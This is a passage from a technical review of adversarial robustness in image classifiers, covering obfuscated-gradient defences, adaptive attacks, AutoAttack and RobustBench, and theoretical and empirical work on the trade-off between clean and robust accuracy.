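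Thermometer encoding is a typical case. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves this code unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers built a special version of PGD to get around this, trained the network against it, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues attacked the network with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the network normally to get its answer but computes the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp rather than a series of jumps. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it worked well enough over many steps to reduce accuracy to 30%. Plain adversarial training kept 47% at the same budget, so the encoding had made the network weaker, because training against a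 weak attack had not taught it to resist a strong one.

Randomness can also make gradients unreliable. One ImageNet defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, and its accuracy was 32.8% under the strongest attack its designers tried. They dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradient over random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. A third cause of unreliable gradients is a very long computation, which makes them vanish or explode. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced this to 9%.

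The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the other was a variant with a claimed accuracy of only 16% at a smaller budget. An adversarially trained network is an ordinary network with no extra component to block the gradient, and gradient attacks succeed against it on many images. Mądry and colleagues had tested with a strong attack, so their published score already included those successes and overstated the network's robustness very little.

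Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Such an attacker could swap in a picture of something else, so accuracy should reach zero.
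- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in the paper that introduced it. Examples made on a different, adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound, which Athalye and colleagues had never claimed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that defences which inject random noise can pass every check and still owe their robustness to obfuscated gradients.

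### Adaptive attacks

Researchers can test a defence more rigorously with an adaptive attack, which they design for that defence with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from the main conferences, although almost all of these had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

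One of them was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the class scores change abruptly. The designers intended this to make gradients useless, and claimed 50.0% robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training. They had run PGD for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues ran it for 400 and saw the loss fluctuate wildly, with the attack finding adversarial examples more or less by chance. At small scale, the loss consisted of flat plateaus with sudden drops between them, so the gradient at any point reflected only the plateau around that point. They therefore averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image. One hundred steps along the averaged gradient reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

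Another defence, The Odds Are Odd, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an input and rejecting it if the class scores shift suspiciously. It claimed to catch 71.4% of attacks. But PGD attacks are easy to spot because they push the network to unusually high confidence in the wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its class scores matched that image's scores. When they also averaged over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and was never detected.

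None of this needed new techniques. The original testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without checking whether it suited theirs. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks because each defence needs its own analysis, which makes it hard to compare large numbers of defences.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a partial solution called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible one.

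The first attack is Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size and can get stuck if that size is poorly chosen. To avoid this, APGD starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

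The second attack keeps APGD but changes the loss, because cross-entropy has a numerical weakness. Suppose the three highest class scores are 10, 8 and 3, with the correct class first. The network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.88, and the gradient is usable. Now multiply every score by 100. The predictions are the same for every image, but the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. A network can therefore look robust merely because its scores are large. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw class scores):

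$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \ne y} s_j - s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}},$$

where $s_y$ is the score of the correct class, $s_j$ is the score of any other class, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is $-2/7$ both before and after the multiplication. The loss becomes positive only when the network gives a wrong answer. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

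The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 defended networks, the best fixed-step PGD attack on cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Choosing the step size automatically lowered this to 54.00%, and switching to the new loss lowered it further, to 48.53%.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary between the correct class and a target class, using a linear approximation of that boundary. It needs gradients of the class scores but not of a loss, so it can work where a loss gradient has vanished, and it succeeds on some images that APGD misses. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified. It uses no gradients, so it is the best of the four against networks whose gradients are jagged or missing.

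The table gives Croce and Hein's results for the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 defences under each attack. The new training loss replaces cross-entropy, Jacobian regularisation constrains the network's input gradients, and bilateral adversarial training is a faster variant of standard adversarial training.

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
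| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| New training loss | 31.40 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.50 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.60 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.40 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Cross-entropy APGD alone gives the network trained with the new loss a robust accuracy of 89.48%, when its true robust accuracy is zero. FAB found no adversarial examples against k-Winners-Take-All, leaving its accuracy at the clean value of 79.28%, but Square Attack worked well. For bilateral adversarial training, robust accuracy under all the attacks combined is almost two percentage points lower than under the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. The three gradient attacks give nearly the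 same result on the network of Mądry and colleagues, as one would expect if its gradients are reliable.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks with AutoAttack. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases, and more than 30 in eight of those. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and that network's designers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation.

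### RobustBench

A fixed test works only for defences that do not interfere with it. Croce and colleagues therefore restricted RobustBench to classifiers that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude most of the tricks that Athalye and colleagues had exposed. They also exclude any genuine defence that uses randomness, and the organisers admit that this may bias the leaderboard. They plan to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for such defences.

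Each entry also needs a public paper and, normally, a copy of the trained network, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. The leaderboard has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy measured under any attack, and anyone may submit a stronger attack.

k-Winners-Take-All prompted a further safeguard. It met the entry rules, but Square Attack lowered its accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, which is one of the five warning signs. The organisers gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now raises a flag whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

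RobustBench's flag doesn't catch every inflated score. MeanSparse adds an operator to an adversarially trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features around their average. Adding it to the leading CIFAR-10 network appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, and RobustBench shows no flag for this entry. But an attack using APGD with BPDA, the technique from 2018, reduced the figure to 73.10%, which is lower than without the operator. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench records a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, also below the original network's 42.66%. RobustBench did flag a defence that adds a differential-equation layer to another trained network. Adversarial examples transferred from the original network cut this defence's score from 71.28% to 64.20%, a larger drop that again left it below the original.

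These cases bear on whether good testing can be automatic. Tramèr and colleagues think it cannot, while the organisers of RobustBench think it mostly can for a restricted class of networks. Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 entries, only four have a best known accuracy more than one point below their AutoAttack score: k-Winners-Take-All, the differential-equation layer and two versions of MeanSparse. All four add an unusual component to the network. AutoAttack has been reliable for conventional networks with adversarial training. However, few entries have been attacked individually by a determined expert, so the true number may be higher than four.

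Elsewhere in the table, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, below the 45.8% they reported in their own paper. ClusTR, a 2020 defence that trains the network to group images into clusters, has 91.03% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, the same as a network with no defence.

### The current leaders

The CIFAR rows below show the standings in April 2026. The ImageNet row comes from the list that Croce and colleagues keep with their code. That list leaves out some leaderboard entries.

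| Dataset | Budget (l-infinity) | Leading network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 78.62 | 59.68 |

Swin-L is a large vision transformer, and MIMIR is a training method that hides parts of images. The two leading CIFAR models were trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

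The ImageNet figure is not comparable with the others because its budget is half as large. The top ImageNet network also leads the next, which scores 59.56%, by only six of the 5,000 images in the standard test. Even with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a score near 74% has a margin of error of almost one percentage point either way, due to chance in the choice of images.

The leaderboard has changed little lately. As of August 2025, RobustBench's code had last been changed on 31 March, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. *VanillaBench*, a study from July 2026, used 98 CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard, the newest of which were from 2024. Entries depend on submissions, so this is weak evidence that research has stalled, and 73.71% may no longer be the best result achieved.

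### Scores and proofs

An empirical score is only an upper bound on robustness, so a low score such as ClusTR's 0% needs no further testing. How far a high score can be trusted depends on how hard people have tried to break the network. Years of stronger attacks have lowered Mądry and colleagues' original result by no more than three points, which is reassuring, but the next network may not fare as well, especially if its designers developed it to score well against AutoAttack.

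A proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Croce and Hein tested a network trained for provable robustness on MNIST digits. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96% at a budget of 0.3, and the proof guaranteed 93.32%, so no future attack within that budget can lower its accuracy by more than another 0.64 points. Such tight proofs are hard to get for large networks on colour photographs, where the main alternative is to classify many noisy copies of an image and choose the most common label.

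Both kinds of figure hold only for the stated threat model. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on their benchmark does not make a network safe to deploy.

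## How much ordinary accuracy is lost, and must it be?

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images. The size of the loss is hard to find in the literature, because papers on new defences tend to leave out what the same network would have scored without the defence. In July 2026, Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* supplied that comparison for 186 defended networks.

### Defended networks against undefended ones

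The 186 networks come from four RobustBench leaderboards. Bunzel took each network's clean accuracy and subtracted several reference accuracies for undefended networks. One reference is the published accuracy of an undefended network with the same architecture. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the training. Another is the best undefended accuracy on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. The table gives the average clean accuracy in per cent and the average gaps in percentage points.

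| Leaderboard | Networks | Clean accuracy | Gap to same architecture | Gap to best undefended | Gap to best, ten most robust only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | −7.59 | −12.01 | −5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | −3.50 | −7.71 | −5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | −17.47 | −29.47 | −21.21 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | −8.52 | −17.88 | −13.06 |

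The gap to the best undefended network overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that network usually also has a different architecture, a better training recipe or more data. On ImageNet, the average gap is 17.88 points when measured from the best undefended network, but 9.48 points from the median one. Bunzel tried to exclude networks trained on extra data, but the best ImageNet score stayed at 91.00%. That score belongs to CoCa, a large image-text model that probably should have been excluded.

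The same-architecture gap also has problems, because 94 of Bunzel's 184 matches are proxies, meaning related architectures with a published undefended accuracy. For CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34% accuracy is the proxy for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. Even the smaller WideResNet-28-10 has a published accuracy of 96.0%, so this proxy probably makes the loss look too small.

The CIFAR-100 figure seems to contain a mistake. Bunzel places a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10; an undefended WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Across exact matches only, the average CIFAR-100 loss is 13.96 points, which is the better estimate even though it rests on just ten networks. The corresponding CIFAR-10 losses are 7.92 points in l-infinity and 4.04 in l2. The ImageNet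 average doesn't change, because all 30 matches were already exact.

Even a comparison between exactly matched networks involves two separate training runs. RobustBench lists an undefended WideResNet-28-10 at 94.78%, over a point below the published 96.0%, so the adversarially trained version at 92.44% has lost either 2.3 or 3.6 points, depending on the baseline. The CIFAR-10 average also includes four defences with less than 2% robust accuracy, which lost some clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. Some of Bunzel's figure captions also contradict the tables. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 network at or below 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%, so the tables are the safer source.

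Every leaderboard shows a loss of clean accuracy. Of the 184 defended networks matched with an undefended counterpart, only two were more accurate than their counterpart, each by 0.4 points or less. The loss has shrunk over time, though, as the average clean accuracy of new ImageNet entries rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024.

### One network at several budgets

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues avoided the matching problem by training the same ResNet architecture on CIFAR-10 with different l-infinity budgets. They measured each model's robust accuracy at the budget used to train it.

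| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20 | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 | 0.99 |
| 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 | 0.08 |
| 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 | 0.00 |

The accuracy loss grows steadily with the budget, from 2.6 points at 2/255 to 12.6 at 8/255. ImageNet's smaller budget partly explains why it doesn't look far worse than CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's comparison. On MNIST, a budget of 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 99.36%, against 99.31% for the undefended network.

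To test whether the network loses accuracy simply because it never sees an unaltered image in training, Tsipras and colleagues made half of each batch clean. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about five points to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell by about four points to 37.56%. The weight $\beta$ in TRADES similarly trades one kind of accuracy for the other.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how the errors are spread across classes. With ten equally common classes, an average drop of eight points could mean eight points in each class, or 40 points in two of them and none in the rest. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports that researchers have found severe disparities between classes in both the accuracy and the robustness of adversarially trained models. It also reports that trying to correct this by giving the weaker classes more weight in the training loss harmed overall performance.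 Anyone who deploys such a network should therefore check each class separately, especially if one class matters much more than the others.

### A task where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a classification task in which no training method can avoid the loss. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

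$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a centre shifted very slightly towards the label.

Let $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The strong feature alone gives the right answer 95% of the time, and a single weak feature only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

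An attacker with an l-infinity budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which moves each feature's mean from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust.

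It might seem that a cleverer classifier could get 99% on both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that it can't. If clean accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$ and the budget is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and to 95% when clean accuracy is 95%, which a classifier can achieve using the strong feature alone.

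The proof depends on inputs where the strong feature and the weak ones point to different labels. In clean data this happens 5% of the time, when the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on only 1% of all inputs, so it must side with the weak features in at least four fifths of these disagreements. The attacker now reverses the weak features. Disagreements make up 95% of inputs, and they look exactly like the natural ones, so the classifier treats them in the same way. It sides with the strong feature in at most one fifth of them, and one fifth of 95% is 19%. (A classifier could also make its errors on inputs where all the features agree, but this would gain it less under attack.)

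The most accurate classifier possible for this task is not robust. More data would not help, because the bound applies even when the distribution is known exactly.

### Brittle patterns in photographs

The weak features in this task play the same role as the brittle patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar effect in a linear classifier that separates fives from sevens in MNIST. The classifier was fairly robust after ordinary training on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

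Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the brittle patterns from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in a robust network's last internal layer as the training image did. They gave the result the training image's label. The new images mostly contained patterns that the robust network used. A network trained on them without adversarial training had good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When they repeated the procedure using an undefended network instead of the robust one, a network trained on the resulting images had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

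These experiments make it likely that a robust network loses accuracy because it ignores patterns that an ordinary network uses, but they don't show that this loss is unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe tasks that contain brittle patterns but still allow a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier. On these tasks, ordinary training finds an accurate but brittle classifier, while robust training finds the perfect one. The task of Tsipras and colleagues would be like this if $p$ were 1, because the strong feature alone would then always give the right label. The important question for real images is whether the robust patterns are sufficient by themselves.

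### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the classes in real image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class in the training set. If this distance is always more than twice the perturbation budget, no allowed changes can make two images from different classes identical. The table gives the smallest distances they found. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

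| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image | Smallest distance within the training set | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicated images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images. The remaining distances between images of different classes are all at least three times the perturbation budget.

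They then proved that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. Suppose the classes of CIFAR-10 are 0.212 apart. An unaltered image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 0.212 from every other class. An attack that moves the image by at most 0.031 leaves it within 0.031 of the cat class and at least 0.181 from the others, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

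Building this classifier requires knowing every possible image of a cat, not just the 6,000 in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to whole distributions but they measured only samples, so the two together don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new images. They expect the gap to matter little, because close pairs of images from different classes seem too rare to appear in the test sets. They also object that the task of Tsipras and colleagues is unrealistic because its classes are not separated. The classes follow bell curves, which have no outer limit and therefore overlap.

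The objection is correct, but measuring distances between samples would not have revealed the overlap. If we drew 50,000 samples from the version of the task with 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair from opposite classes would be more than 4 apart, because two samples almost always differ greatly in at least one of so many noisy features. That distance is over 60 times the budget of 0.06. The samples would pass the separation test far more easily than CIFAR-10 does, yet accuracy and robustness would still unavoidably conflict. In high dimensions, a large distance between samples is therefore weak evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists.

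A better argument is that people are good at recognising photographs and don't notice changes of 8/255, so they are both accurate and robust to such changes. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) conclude from this, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and replied that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. Human vision shows that high accuracy is compatible with robustness, but not that the last few points of benchmark accuracy are too.

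Yang and colleagues' training results provide stronger evidence. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. Under PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.51% on the test images. An undefended network's accuracy on clean images dropped much less, from 100% in training to 93.81% in testing. So the adversarially trained network could fit both clean and attacked training images well, but it had trouble with new images.

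Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this gap with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. An undefended network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy, so more than half of the TRADES network's loss remained. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10. With a larger $\beta$, dropout raised accuracy under PGD by nearly four points but clean accuracy only from 84.46% to 84.69%, about nine points below an undefended network. So some of the loss comes from training methods that generalise poorly.

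### Classifiers that are too simple

If robust and accurate classifiers exist, there must be a reason training doesn't find them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, suggested that they may have to be more complex than ordinary classifiers, and constructed tasks where this is provably true.

In one example, every input value is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label with probability 0.51. With 100,000 values, a linear classifier can add them up. The sum is typically about 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so the classifier is almost always right. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000 and reverse the answer. But a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes the attack and loses no accuracy.

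Among linear classifiers that add up some chosen subset of the values, Nakkiran proved that

$$\text{adversarial error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some constant $\gamma$. As the clean error approaches zero, the adversarial error approaches 100%. The task itself doesn't force this, because the rounding classifier escapes it. The restriction to simple classifiers does.

Rounding is only a small addition, so Nakkiran built a more extreme task in which the label is the output of a function that is extremely hard to compute. The input contains the function's arguments and also the answer, encoded so faintly that an attacker can erase it. An ordinary classifier reads the answer and is always right, but a robust classifier has to compute the function, which can take exponentially longer.

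Nakkiran says that such an extreme, uncomputable function is unlikely in nature. But the task is an exaggerated version of a real situation, in which a network can use a brittle pattern instead of recognising the object, which is harder. The explanation also fits a result from Mądry and colleagues, who found that widening a network raised its clean accuracy more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that capacity is the whole problem, since large networks can fit even randomly labelled images perfectly. That objection is not decisive, because a network can memorise its training images without having a boundary that is robust around new ones.

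### Too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to limited training data instead. They showed that additional, correctly labelled examples can make a model less accurate even when the model class includes a perfect model.

Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$, a linear model with weights $(1, 0, 1)$. The only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$, with $y = 1$. Many sets of weights fit it, and training produces the smallest, $(0, 0, 1)$. The first weight is wrong by 1 and the other two are right. Now add the example $(1, 1, 0)$, also with the correct value $y = 1$. The smallest weights that fit both examples are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$, so the first two weights are each wrong by 0.5.

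Whether adding the example helps depends on the data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and their average squares are 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 10 = 2.75$. The new example was correct, but it did not determine all the weights, and the values that training produced increased the error. Adversarial training can do the same, because it adds many examples close to the training images but does not determine the model's predictions elsewhere. In the linear case, the harm disappears once the examples determine all the weights.

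If the explanation is right, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 and suggest that the loss might vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training with few images sometimes raised clean accuracy, particularly on MNIST, and that the loss appeared as they added more. Extrapolating either trend to unlimited data is risky. Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that unlabelled data can remove the loss in linear regression, so extra data is an obvious remedy to try.

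### Two theorems from October 2026

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, asked how far the ideal robust classifier is from the ideal ordinary one when there is no limit on the classifiers' complexity. For two classes, the ideal ordinary classifier chooses the more likely class at every point. The paper defines the distance between the two classifiers as the furthest that any point in one classifier's region for a class lies from the other classifier's region for the same class.

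They proved that this distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072, so making $\varepsilon$ a thousand times smaller hardly changes the earlier bound. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the new bound when the boundary is smooth.

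The theorem supports Nakkiran's view that flexible classifiers need not lose much accuracy, but it doesn't establish how many percentage points an image classifier must lose, because it limits how far the boundary moves rather than how many images end up on the wrong side, and its constant depends on the data. It also assumes that both classes have smoothly varying densities and that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other farther from the boundary. With finite data, Morris and colleagues require roughly $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ samples, where $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this would be more than $10^{6900}$ images.

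Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that for another kind of data the loss of ordinary accuracy persists even with unlimited data. The model is a transformer with simplified attention that uses labelled examples of a new task to classify a new input, without changing its weights. The two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same spread, described by the covariance $\Sigma$.

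In this setting the best ordinary classifier weights the features by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and the best robust one by $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the l2 budget. For example, one of two independent features might have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The ordinary classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40, because the second feature is weak but very consistent. Its clean accuracy is 98.7%, but an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.51 reduces its accuracy to almost zero. For this budget $\tau$ is 1, and the robust weights are about 0.5 and 0.1. Clean accuracy falls to 84.6% and robust accuracy rises to 69.1%. If both features had the same standard deviation, the two classifiers would weight them in the same proportions, and robustness would not reduce clean accuracy.

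Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class image tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop within the variation between runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. The trade-off can therefore be much better on one dataset than on another.

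The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Accuracy and robustness must conflict when the attacker can reverse evidence that the most accurate classifier needs and the remaining evidence can't replace it. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, this requires a budget of at least $2\eta$ and a strong feature that is sometimes wrong. The theorem of Morris and colleagues applies as the budget becomes small for fixed data, so it allows a large loss at any particular budget. If the classes are truly separated by more than twice the budget, accuracy and robustness need not conflict, and any loss comes from limited data, limited models or imperfect training.

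Nobody has shown which case applies to photographs at 8/255. Clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaderboards has risen overall, despite falling in some years, which suggests that much of the early loss was avoidable. It's less clear that the remaining loss is avoidable, particularly on CIFAR-100, where even the ten most robust networks average 15 points lower clean accuracy than the median undefended network.

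### Combining two networks

Most attempts to reduce the loss of accuracy change how the network is trained. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists methods that reweight the inputs, regularise the attention or redefine the labels. Another approach combines the outputs of an ordinary network, kept for its accuracy, with those of a robust one.

The simplest combination is a weighted average of the two networks' class probabilities. Suppose the robust network has weight 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4. If an attacker makes the ordinary network give a wrong class probability 1, while the robust network still gives the correct class 0.8 and that wrong class 0.1, the correct class gets $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ and the wrong one $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.46$, so the combined answer is still right. On a clean image of a cat, the robust network might wrongly give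 "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.3, while the ordinary network gives "cat" 1. The average is then 0.58 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", so the combined answer is again right.

In general, if the robust network has weight $\alpha$, the ordinary network can override its prediction only when the robust network's lead for its top class is at most $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is two thirds in this example. The combination therefore works well if the robust network has high confidence when it is right under attack and low confidence when it is wrong on clean images. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, averaging would only trade ordinary accuracy against robust accuracy.

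Two published methods combine networks in more elaborate ways. MixedNUTS mixes their outputs nonlinearly and needs no additional training. Adaptive smoothing adds a third network to control the mixing. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results on RobustBench with those of a single robust network that has the same architecture as their robust component. All three robust networks used 50 million synthetic training images. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

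| Classifier | Networks | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single robust network | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| MixedNUTS | ResNet-152 and WideResNet-70-16 | 95.19 | 69.71 |
| Adaptive smoothing | ResNet-152, WideResNet-70-16 and a mixing network | 95.23 | 68.06 |

MixedNUTS has almost two points more clean accuracy than the single network and about one point less robust accuracy. This is a much better trade-off than Tsipras and colleagues got by mixing clean images into the training batches. Adaptive smoothing has nearly the same clean accuracy as MixedNUTS but is less robust. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* lists MixedNUTS as having the smallest gap to the best undefended CIFAR-10 network, 4.27 points, but that gap corresponds to adaptive smoothing's clean accuracy of 95.23%.

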